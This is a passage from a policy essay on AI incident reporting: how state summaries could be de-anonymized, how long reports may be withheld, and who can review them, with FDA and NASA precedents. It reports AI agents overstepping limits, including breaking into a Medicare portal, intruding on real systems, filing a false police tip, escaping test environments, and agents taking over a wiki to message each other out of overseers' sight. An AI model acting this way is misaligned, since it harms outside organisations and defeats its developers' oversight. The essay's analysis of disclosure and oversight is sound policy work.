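Illinois and New York will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Companies must renew the Illinois statement every year. New York requires renewal every two years, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The lists leave out smaller frontier developers, which must also report incidents, but there are probably few of them.

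The Illinois General Assembly's act also requires developers to post a frontier model's release date, intended uses and kinds of output when they release it. Readers could match these details against an anonymized summary to identify the company, much as voter lists can be used to identify people in anonymized records. California could still change how many companies file reports, since Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices the state has yet to make.

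### Eight companies and six reports

In this invented example, a state office receives six reports in a year from a pool of eight companies. Someone who follows the industry already knows the following about them.

| Company | Has had a frontier model since | Model weights | Makes agents | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | April | Secret | Yes | Staff and customers |
| B | Before January | Secret | Yes | Staff |
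| C | Before January | Secret | No | Customers |
| D | Before January | Public | Yes | Customers |
| E | Before January | Public | No | Customers |
| F | Before January | Public | No | Customers |
| G | June | Public | No | Customers |
| H | October | Secret | Yes | Customers |

The office removes the companies' names and publishes the month of each incident, the type of event, and whether it involved internal use. A reader can then rule companies out:

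- A company with no frontier model that month can't be the source.
- Nobody can steal weights that a company has already made public.
- In this example, only agents escape their developer's control.
- An internal incident needs a company whose staff use its models, and any other incident needs one with customers.

| Report | Month | Type of event | Internal use | Possible sources from the month | After adding the type | After adding internal use |
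|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | Loss of control | Yes | 5 | 2 | B |
| 2 | March | Stolen weights | No | 5 | 2 | C |
| 3 | May | Loss of control | No | 6 | 3 | A or D |
| 4 | July | Loss of control | Yes | 7 | 3 | A or B |
| 5 | September | Stolen weights | No | 7 | 3 | A or C |
| 6 | November | Loss of control | Yes | 8 | 4 | A or B |

The month alone leaves at least five possible companies for every report. The type of event narrows that to between two and four. With all three columns, a reader can identify the company behind two of the reports and narrow each of the others to two candidates.

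Then a journalist asks company A about the summary, and A truthfully replies that it filed no reports. Each of the four remaining reports could have come only from A or one other company, so readers of the news story can work out that report 3 came from D, reports 4 and 6 from B, and report 5 from C. A didn't mention its competitors and may have known nothing about their incidents. Companies with a clean record have good reason to give this answer, and the office would struggle to stop them.

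No office can fully prevent readers from identifying the company behind a report. Sweeney acknowledges that a data publisher can't always know what each reader already knows, and *Security Science* makes the same point about information from outside the database.

Readers can also guess wrong. If D's staff had been using its agents without disclosing it, report 1 might have come from D, and the reader would have blamed B. A badly anonymized summary can expose one company and damage the reputation of another.

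### Blanking the small counts

The office could publish totals instead of separate reports, and leave blank every count below three.

| Figure | True count | Published | Companies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Each month with a report | 1 | Blank | 1 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Stolen weights | 2 | Blank | 1 |
| Internal use | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| No internal use | 3 | 3 | 2 |

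The summary no longer shows the months, but anyone can work out the blanked number for stolen weights by subtracting four from six. To hide that number, the office would have to blank the four as well, and the summary would then no longer show what kinds of incidents occurred.

The figure for internal use meets the threshold even though all three reports came from B. Readers know that only A and B have staff using their models, so A's denial would again identify B. The office could fix this by requiring each figure to include reports from at least three companies, but then it could publish only the total of six.

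Companies can also subtract their own reports from the totals. Company B knows that it had three of the four losses of control, so exactly one happened elsewhere. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that someone who knows the publication rules could exploit this deliberately, by filing carefully written reports and using the totals to learn about a competitor's incident. With a threshold of three, two false reports would be enough to reveal a rival's single incident. California and Illinois both accept reports from the public, but officials don't have to review them. Officials could reduce this risk by counting only incidents they have confirmed.

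### Adding random noise

Differential privacy instead guarantees that the published figures would have been nearly as likely if any one record had been missing, so nobody can be confident from the figures that the record exists. An office usually achieves this by adding a random number, positive or negative, to each count. Smaller values of a setting called epsilon (*ε*) give a stronger guarantee.

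For a single count that one report can change by at most 1, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*. If *ε* = 1, the noise has an average size of 1, and removing a report changes the chance of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7. This protects a single report, but a company might have filed three. Hiding whether that company appears at all requires noise three times as large.

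| True count | Average error when protecting one report | Average error when protecting a company with up to three reports | Chance that the company-level figure is zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 300% | 36% |
| 2 | 50% | 150% | 26% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% | 18% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 13% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 9% |

An average error of three hardly matters in a count of 30,000 hospital patients, but in a summary of critical AI incidents it could make a year with one incident look like a year with four or none. A larger *ε* would make the numbers more accurate but protect the companies less. If the office published more tables under the same overall guarantee, it would also have to add more noise.

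### What a total leaves out

In the example, company B lost control of an agent during internal use in February, July and November. The totals would be the same if three different companies had each done so once. Three incidents at B suggest that it failed to fix something, while one incident at each of three companies suggests a weakness they share. A regulator, a customer and another developer would each want to respond differently to the two cases.

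The totals might not even follow the same counting rule. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. An office that treated B's three escapes as one continuing problem would report four incidents that year instead of six, and readers couldn't tell which rule it had used unless the office told them.

Totals also omit the cause, the repair and the people harmed. A useful account of what caused an incident involving an agent can be long. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, want investigators to have the sequence of steps the agent took, including which tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much freedom it had. A count includes none of this, and little of it fits in the states' incident forms. The California and Illinois offices could add general lessons to their summaries, but with only eight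 companies, even a short description of a failed safeguard may reveal which company it belonged to.

### The medical-device reports that doctors couldn't see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept a very large set of medical device reports out of its public database, MAUDE, until 2019. Manufacturers must tell the agency about injuries and malfunctions, and individual reports normally go into MAUDE. Under the alternative summary reporting programme, which began in 1997, a manufacturer could get an exemption for well-known problems with a particular device and instead send the FDA summaries, generally every quarter, that the public didn't see.

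In *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Jeff Shuren, the director of the agency's device centre, counts 108 exemptions over the life of the programme. He defends the programme as a way to review familiar problems efficiently and concentrate on new ones, and notes that product labels often already described the risks. That was a reasonable aim, given that a former FDA official recalled about 15 staff reading thousands of nearly identical reports a month.

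KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* recounts how journalists uncovered the programme. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, had seen a surgical stapler lock up during an operation and found nothing about the problem in MAUDE. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Reporters searched public records for passing references to the exemptions and questioned the FDA for months before it confirmed the scale of the programme.

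In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Across all devices, at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, had never heard of the database.

After the story appeared in March 2019, the FDA's commissioner had no immediate plans to release the reports, according to KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*. That June the agency revoked the last exemptions, which 13 manufacturers still held, and posted the data. KFF Health News counts 5.7 million reports, while the FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists over six million records, some of which update earlier ones. The agency said it hadn't published them before because their format didn't suit MAUDE.

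The released files name the manufacturer, brand and model, and use codes for the type of event and the fault, but they have no narrative column. In 2022, the FDA added codes for what happened to patients. A surgeon can now at least find out that a particular stapler malfunctioned thousands of times, which an anonymized total for "surgical devices" would not show.

Even experts can learn little from a summary, as a related exemption shows. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public "injury" report with a spreadsheet for the FDA that covered as many as 1,175 patients who had sued. In February 2019 the agency showed outside advisers 476 adverse events from 2017 for one type of mesh. It didn't tell them that mesh makers had filed nearly 12,000 lawsuit-related reports that year, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. An FDA spokeswoman said those reports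 lacked the detail to show whether they were relevant.

The FDA had held the stapler reports for years, but it began reviewing stapler safety only after the story ran, and later put the devices under stricter oversight. This is some evidence that publicity makes officials act, though they may already have been planning a review. In *Reports Of Patients' Deaths Linked To Heart Devices Lurk Below Radar*, Jewett (2019) found that thousands of death reports were still reaching the FDA through a separate exemption, and that the public could wait up to two years to get them.

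The comparison with AI is imperfect because the FDA's programme existed to save paperwork, not to protect manufacturers' identities, and the states have said openly that they will keep AI reports confidential. The doctors' main mistake was assuming that MAUDE was complete. Readers of a state's AI summary could make the same mistake if the office leaves out incidents for security or trade-secret reasons without saying so.

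### Coarser categories and bigger pools

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports leave out narrative text and use broad categories, so that each contains enough reports. They would give investigators and courts more detail than the public. They recognise that rare combinations of categories either identify a company or disappear when the office adds noise or blanks small counts. Their advice suits attacks on AI agents, which could affect any of the many businesses that use agents. But with eight companies and six reports, even two types of event were too many for each to contain enough reports.

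Pooling several years of reports would help somewhat. Five years like the invented one would produce 30 reports, and more of the eight companies would probably have filed at least one in each category. But there would still be only eight companies, readers would wait years for details, and the categories would have to stay the same while the technology changed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". An office could publish a bare total every year and a fuller table every few years, which seems better than doing only one.

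Pooling reports from California, New York and Illinois would add very few companies, because the three laws define frontier developers and critical safety incidents almost identically. Companies would report many incidents to all three states, which would have to match the reports to avoid counting the same incident three times.

The main reason for California and New York to cooperate is that separate summaries could undo each other's protections. Sweeney describes two US government departments that declassified different parts of the same documents, so a reader with both versions could reconstruct the original. If California published incidents by type and New York published them by month, a reader might combine the two. One joint summary, or at least one agreed set of categories, would prevent this.

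Requiring companies to report more kinds of incident might do more for anonymity than any of these methods. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals to expand incident reporting, after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If every such escape had to be reported, several companies might appear in most categories each year. Including businesses that only use AI models would make the group of reporting companies much larger. But a case that made headlines would still be easy to recognise.

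### Protecting a company and protecting a person

*A-COMPASS* uses the word "individual" for both a citizen and a company, and the mathematics of hiding them is the same, but the reasons for hiding them are quite different. An engineer who reports a mistake could lose a job and struggle to find another in a small industry. A company might lose customers or a lawsuit, but it has lawyers and can publish its own account. Removing the engineer's name also does the public almost no harm, since nobody needs it to avoid the same failure, while removing the company's name prevents customers from comparing developers and victims from finding out who harmed them.

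Before the FDA publishes a medical device report, it must delete the identity of whoever reported the event and of the hospital or clinic where it happened, but it names the manufacturer. It receives over two million such reports a year. This shows that an agency can run such a system on a large scale, but not that AI companies would volunteer reports under their own names, because the law requires device manufacturers to file. NASA withholds the names of pilots and, usually, their airlines, which works better when thousands of people at many airlines file reports.

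Naming the company makes it harder to hide which employee spotted the problem. If a public entry said that it was someone on the night monitoring team, the company would know who it was, even though the public wouldn't. For that employee, *k* is the size of the team on duty. An agency should therefore also remove details of how the incident came to light, unless they help explain the cause, as when staff ignored an alert.

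Editing a report can't always hide who filed it, because sometimes only one person knew what it describes. Illinois deals with this partly by requiring large developers to let employees who manage the risk of critical incidents raise serious concerns anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. It also bars developers from retaliating against those employees for taking serious concerns to officials. Employees need this protection even when the anonymous channel works, because an employer can often guess who filed a report.

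## How long may a report be withheld, and who can overrule the decision?

Withholding a report for a month protects users while engineers fix the flaw, but a year of secrecy after the repair mainly protects the company. Outsiders can tell which interest the secrecy serves only if they know when the report was written and when the flaw was fixed, and companies often leave out at least one of these dates.

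### Four clocks

Hoefer finds at least three clocks in the story of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. For comparing cases it helps to have four:

- from the event until the company detects it
- from detection until the company notifies a government body
- from detection until it notifies the people or organisations affected
- from the first of those notices until there is a public account

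The table applies them to three cases from 2026. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| | Australian Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip | Gemini intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July | May |
| Event to detection | Up to 54 days | 72 days | About 7 to 13 weeks, until the testing firm told the labs |
| Detection to official notice | At least 29 days | 9 days | No notice publicly known |
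| Detection to notice to those affected | At least 29 days (the same email) | 9 days (the same notice) | Google has given no date |
| Notice to public account | About 14 days | 2 days | Unknown |
| Event to public account | About 97 days | 83 days | 110 to 140 days |

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency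 responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours.

The government then added its own delays. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

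Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI later apologised. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A company that fears getting a first report wrong should label it preliminary rather than leave the owner of a vulnerable server uninformed for a month.

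ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but all except nine days of it passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. Little harm resulted, because the department's system had flagged the tip as spam and homicide investigators never received it.

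A deadline that starts at detection gives a company no reason to search its old records for incidents, because the deadline never starts for an incident it doesn't detect. The federal practices published in October partly address this by recommending tamper-resistant logs, which would let someone else later check when the warning signs appeared.

The Gemini intrusions happened during a hacking exercise that an outside firm, Irregular, ran for Google (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, but Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords to get into one real system and used credentials from a public repository to get into two others. It stopped after identifying the companies as real.

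Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, and Fischer and Presta note that it did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. It is hard to see what the wait protected, since Irregular attributes the intrusions to the same security issues that had caused incidents at other labs, and Anthropic had published its own account of such incidents on 30 July. Google has said that it contacted the affected companies, but not when. The delay was much more serious if it left those companies, and not only the public, uninformed until September, because they could have used that time to protect themselves.

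Even the detection date can be disputed. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar again asks Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity, including unexpected network traffic, before 23 July, a question Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed. A company could truthfully give the date on which it understood an incident and leave out an alert that its staff had dismissed a month earlier.

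### When OpenAI's six days begin

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with targets of six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. These periods appear to start once OpenAI's safety and alignment teams have reviewed a case and put it on one of these tracks. Fried and Sabin report no other starting point, and a case can hardly be "ready for disclosure" before anyone has reviewed it. If so, the targets limit only the delay after the review. OpenAI could still meet its target if an employee noticed something in January and the review finished in March.

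The first batch of reports suggests that an incident can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI described the six cases as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI noticed that case no earlier than mid-March, at least four and a half months after it happened.

OpenAI also has a slower track, generally for complex cases that involve third parties. In Fried and Sabin's account, it has no fixed number of days. The Medicare breach would presumably go there, as would any other break-in at an outside organisation. The fixed targets therefore apply mostly to incidents that stayed inside OpenAI, while the people who most urgently need information are promised it with no deadline. The owner may need time to fix the flaw before technical details are published, but that doesn't explain delaying an initial notice,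 which OpenAI allows itself to publish before it finishes investigating.

OpenAI may also delay details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations. "Legal" could cover a great deal, as it could in the draft rules for SAFE's 30-day public reports. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in the framework that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine. But under its procedure, outsiders can examine a case only after OpenAI decides to release it.

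### How securities law limits delay

US securities law does not let a publicly traded company decide for itself to delay disclosing a material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, the company must disclose the incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The company has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder the repair.

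A company can wait longer on security grounds only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The permitted delays are:

- up to 30 days at first
- up to 30 more if the risk continues
- up to 60 more in extraordinary circumstances, for national security only

After those 120 days, the company needs an exemption from the SEC to delay disclosure any further. Embarrassment and the prospect of a lawsuit are not permitted grounds for delay.

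Company filings show at least two uses of the exception, and there may be others that companies have not described. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. F5, which makes networking equipment, discovered in August 2025 that hackers linked to a foreign state had stolen source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. It disclosed this 67 days later, after one approved delay, and released fixes at the same time. Google, unlike AT&T, did not need anyone's permission when it waited about seven or eight weeks after Irregular's notice.

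The SEC's rule would not have helped much with the Gemini intrusions, even though Google's parent company is publicly traded. The rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them, but Google's model had endangered other people's systems. Three small intrusions would probably not have been material to Google's investors either.

A legislature could use the same structure for AI but change what triggers disclosure. A developer would publish a short account within days of confirming an incident, leaving out the method. It could withhold the whole account only if an official certified a specific danger, and the certificate would expire. The rule would share a weakness with securities law, because the company would decide when it had confirmed the incident and therefore when the deadline started. An official might also approve every request, particularly if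 the incident embarrassed the government too.

### How Project Zero limits delay

Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. When it finds one, it tells the maker privately and normally allows 90 days for a fix. If the maker releases a fix within that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days for users to install it, then publishes the details. If there is no fix after 90 days, it generally publishes anyway, though it may allow up to 14 more days for a fix that is nearly ready. For flaws that attackers are already using, the initial limit is seven days.

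In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of notifying the public earlier about flaws it has reported. About a week after reporting a flaw to the product's maker, it now publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline ends, but doesn't describe the flaw. Companies that include the product in their own products can then prepare for a fix, and everyone can see whether the maker met the deadline.

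An AI register could do the same. A week after a report, it could list the developer, the system, the date and when the rest would become public, without describing how the agent escaped. Customers could then ask questions, and legislators could notice a missed deadline. It would also be harder for an office to leave an incident out of its yearly summary unnoticed.

Project Zero's deadlines work because the team already has the details and the maker can't stop it from publishing them. When an agent misbehaves inside a company, usually only the company has the details. A state office that receives an incident report could play Project Zero's role, but only if the report contained enough to be worth publishing and the law required the office to release it. A 90-day limit might also be too short for some AI weaknesses, since a developer can block one version of a trick while others still work.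 Extensions would then have to be possible, preferably granted by someone other than the developer.

Suppose each rule had applied to the Medicare breach and every time limit had started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had detected the breach.

| Rule | Date | Who would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 15 August | Officials |
| Securities rule, four business days | 18 August | The public |
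| Project Zero's early notice, about a week | 19 August | The public, without a description of the flaw |
| OpenAI's six business days | 20 August | The public |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | Officials |
| OpenAI's 12 business days | 28 August | The public |
| What actually happened | 10 September | Services Australia |
| What actually happened | 24 September | The public |
| Project Zero's 90 days | 10 November | The public, in full |

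None of these rules covered the breach. It doesn't appear to meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI isn't publicly traded, and its own framework did not yet exist. If the rules had applied, the short deadlines would all have passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The longest delays under the securities rule could have postponed public disclosure until 16 December, but an official would have had to approve each one.

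### The date that the Commission withheld

Outsiders cannot easily enforce a deadline if nobody will reveal when the report arrived. This happened with DSEwiki, a German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to pass messages to each other. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective then found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

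The researchers published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

A European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, then confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report on the wiki but would not say when, and nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that whether OpenAI met the AI Act's standard of "without undue delay" depends on that date. If OpenAI filed in July, the EU's system worked and the Commission knew well before the public did, but if it filed on 6 September, the researchers had probably prompted the report.

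The date wouldn't help anyone hijack another wiki. The Commission may have wanted to avoid prejudging whether the report was late, which is reasonable while officials are still looking into a case but less so afterwards. Someone could request the date under the EU's general law on access to documents, and the Commission would need a ground for refusing even that one line.

It is also unclear which deadline applied. The code of practice that OpenAI signed gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents had taken over an almost unused website, stolen nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly fits. The AI Act also may not cover agents running on a model the company hasn't released.

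Regnier said that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do next. The AI Office seems to have applied that standard to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. This is the best recent example of a regulator making good use of a confidential report. The office knew enough to see that something was missing, and since August the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

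The public still can't tell what the report lacked. OpenAI might have left out a technical cause, a repair plan or the fact that its staff had seen warning signs in May, and the public would judge the company's candor very differently depending on which it was.

### NASA and the pilots' answers

Officials sometimes have their own reasons to withhold safety information. NASA, which pilots trust with their confidential reports, gave an example in 2007. Between 2001 and 2004, its contractors had telephoned about 24,000 pilots to ask how often they experienced problems such as near-collisions, bird strikes and runway incidents. The project cost roughly $11 million. NASA hoped that questioning a sample of pilots would show how common each problem was, which voluntary reports can't do.

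The Associated Press spent more than a year trying to get the results of NASA's aviation survey. NASA refused, saying the data could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. It had also told its contractor to delete its copies of the data. Early accounts suggested that some events, including bird strikes and near-collisions, were at least twice as common in the survey as in the government's other records.

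After the AP reported the refusal in October 2007, a House committee demanded the data and held a hearing. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, rejected the commercial justification for withholding it and promised to release what NASA could without identifying pilots. NASA published an edited version on 31 December, but its thousands of pages were hard to analyse by computer, and the agency had no plans to study the results itself.

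In 2009 a National Research Council panel found serious problems in how NASA had designed and run the survey, which made the data worse than either side had assumed. The panel advised against using the public data to calculate how often safety events happened. NASA's edits to protect pilots also limited what outsiders could do with the answers.

The airlines had some reason to fear misleading headlines. But without the secrecy, outside experts might have caught the survey's faults years earlier, while NASA could still have fixed the questions. NASA first justified withholding the data on grounds that would have protected the airlines, but it always had a better reason to withhold parts of the data, because it had promised the pilots confidentiality.

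People who already know what to ask for are often best placed to challenge a refusal. In this case, a reporter knew that the survey existed, and Congress could put pressure on NASA. Outsiders may not know that a confidential AI report exists, and nobody may be able to put similar pressure on whoever holds it.

### Who may look, and who may publish

California, New York and Illinois give several people some access to incident reports or the facts behind them. None of these people clearly has the power to order publication of a report that the laws exempt.

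| Reviewer | What they may see | Whether they can order publication |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | The report, if a judge needs it to decide a case | Not of an exempt report in a records case; in a lawsuit, they can order disclosure to the other side |
| Legislators | Copies that officials choose to send | Not under these laws, but they can change the laws |
| Attorneys general | In Illinois, every company report; in California and New York, reports that reach them | No, but they can describe the facts in a lawsuit |
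| Independent auditors | In Illinois from 2028, whatever they reasonably need to check compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | No; the company publishes a redacted copy of the audit |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they learn in their jobs | No |

A judge reviewing a refused records request would mostly consider whether the document is an exempt incident report, not whether releasing it would do harm. In Illinois, the requester could instead ask the public access counselor to review the refusal. The counselor works for the attorney general, whose office receives the incident reports, but this is unlikely to change the outcome because the wording of the exemption allows little discretion.

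Lawsuits over the incident itself can reveal more. The Illinois act doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, such as a company's failure to file a report, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Someone suing for negligence could ask the court to order the company to hand over internal records, which may contain far more than the state received. A judge can limit who reads them, and many cases settle before a trial makes anything public. ABC News reports that one group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

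The Medicare case shows that legislators can do more than the state AI laws suggest. ABC News in Australia obtained OpenAI's email to the tips inbox, but many details of the government's response came out because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence. On 23 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's email, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of it through parliament. The documents were awkward for both the government and the company, which suggests that the request worked.

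American legislators have had less success with the companies, including when they demanded OpenAI's records, according to Mission Local. A committee with subpoena power could compel a company to answer, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't, which may be why Anthropic could skip a question about early warning signs.

An attorney general can investigate an incident, as California's is doing with the Hugging Face breach, and can put the facts in a public complaint. But if the company reported on time and broke no other law, the attorney general would have no case to bring, and the report would probably stay secret even if other developers could learn a lot from it.

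The Illinois auditors will have unusually good access, because they can demand unredacted versions of everything published under the act. METR's investigators, by contrast, needed OpenAI's invitation and agreed not to examine its safeguards. The Illinois auditors' pay can't depend on what they find, and neither they nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. But the company may stop them from copying documents or taking notes, and their audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks, not its separate section on incident reporting. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical incidents, so an auditor would need to see that, but the act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company told the state about each incident.

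An affected organisation can sometimes make public what a developer has withheld, which no reviewer can do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police identified themselves anyway. Their statement, quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), described the tip and mentioned that Anthropic was about to publish its report. They could do this only because Anthropic had told them, so the deadline for notifying affected parties matters for public disclosure as well as for repairs.

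Employees may know about an incident before any of these people. In Illinois, employees who manage the risk of critical incidents are protected only if they have reasonable cause to think that their employer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the emergency agency, the attorney general (including through the Workplace Rights Hotline), a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If they use the company's anonymous channel, the company must share their concerns every quarter with its directors and officers, except those accused.

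The Illinois act also has a drafting error in its exemption of employee reports from records requests. The exemption covers reports made "under Section 30", but the employee protections are in section 20, and section 30 covers how the act fits with other laws. A court would probably correct the mistake, but an employee deciding whether to write to the state would surely want the legislature to fix it first.

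The act also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. An engineer who thought officials were ignoring an incident report could complain to the attorney general, who would already have a copy, but the act wouldn't protect them if they showed it to a reporter.
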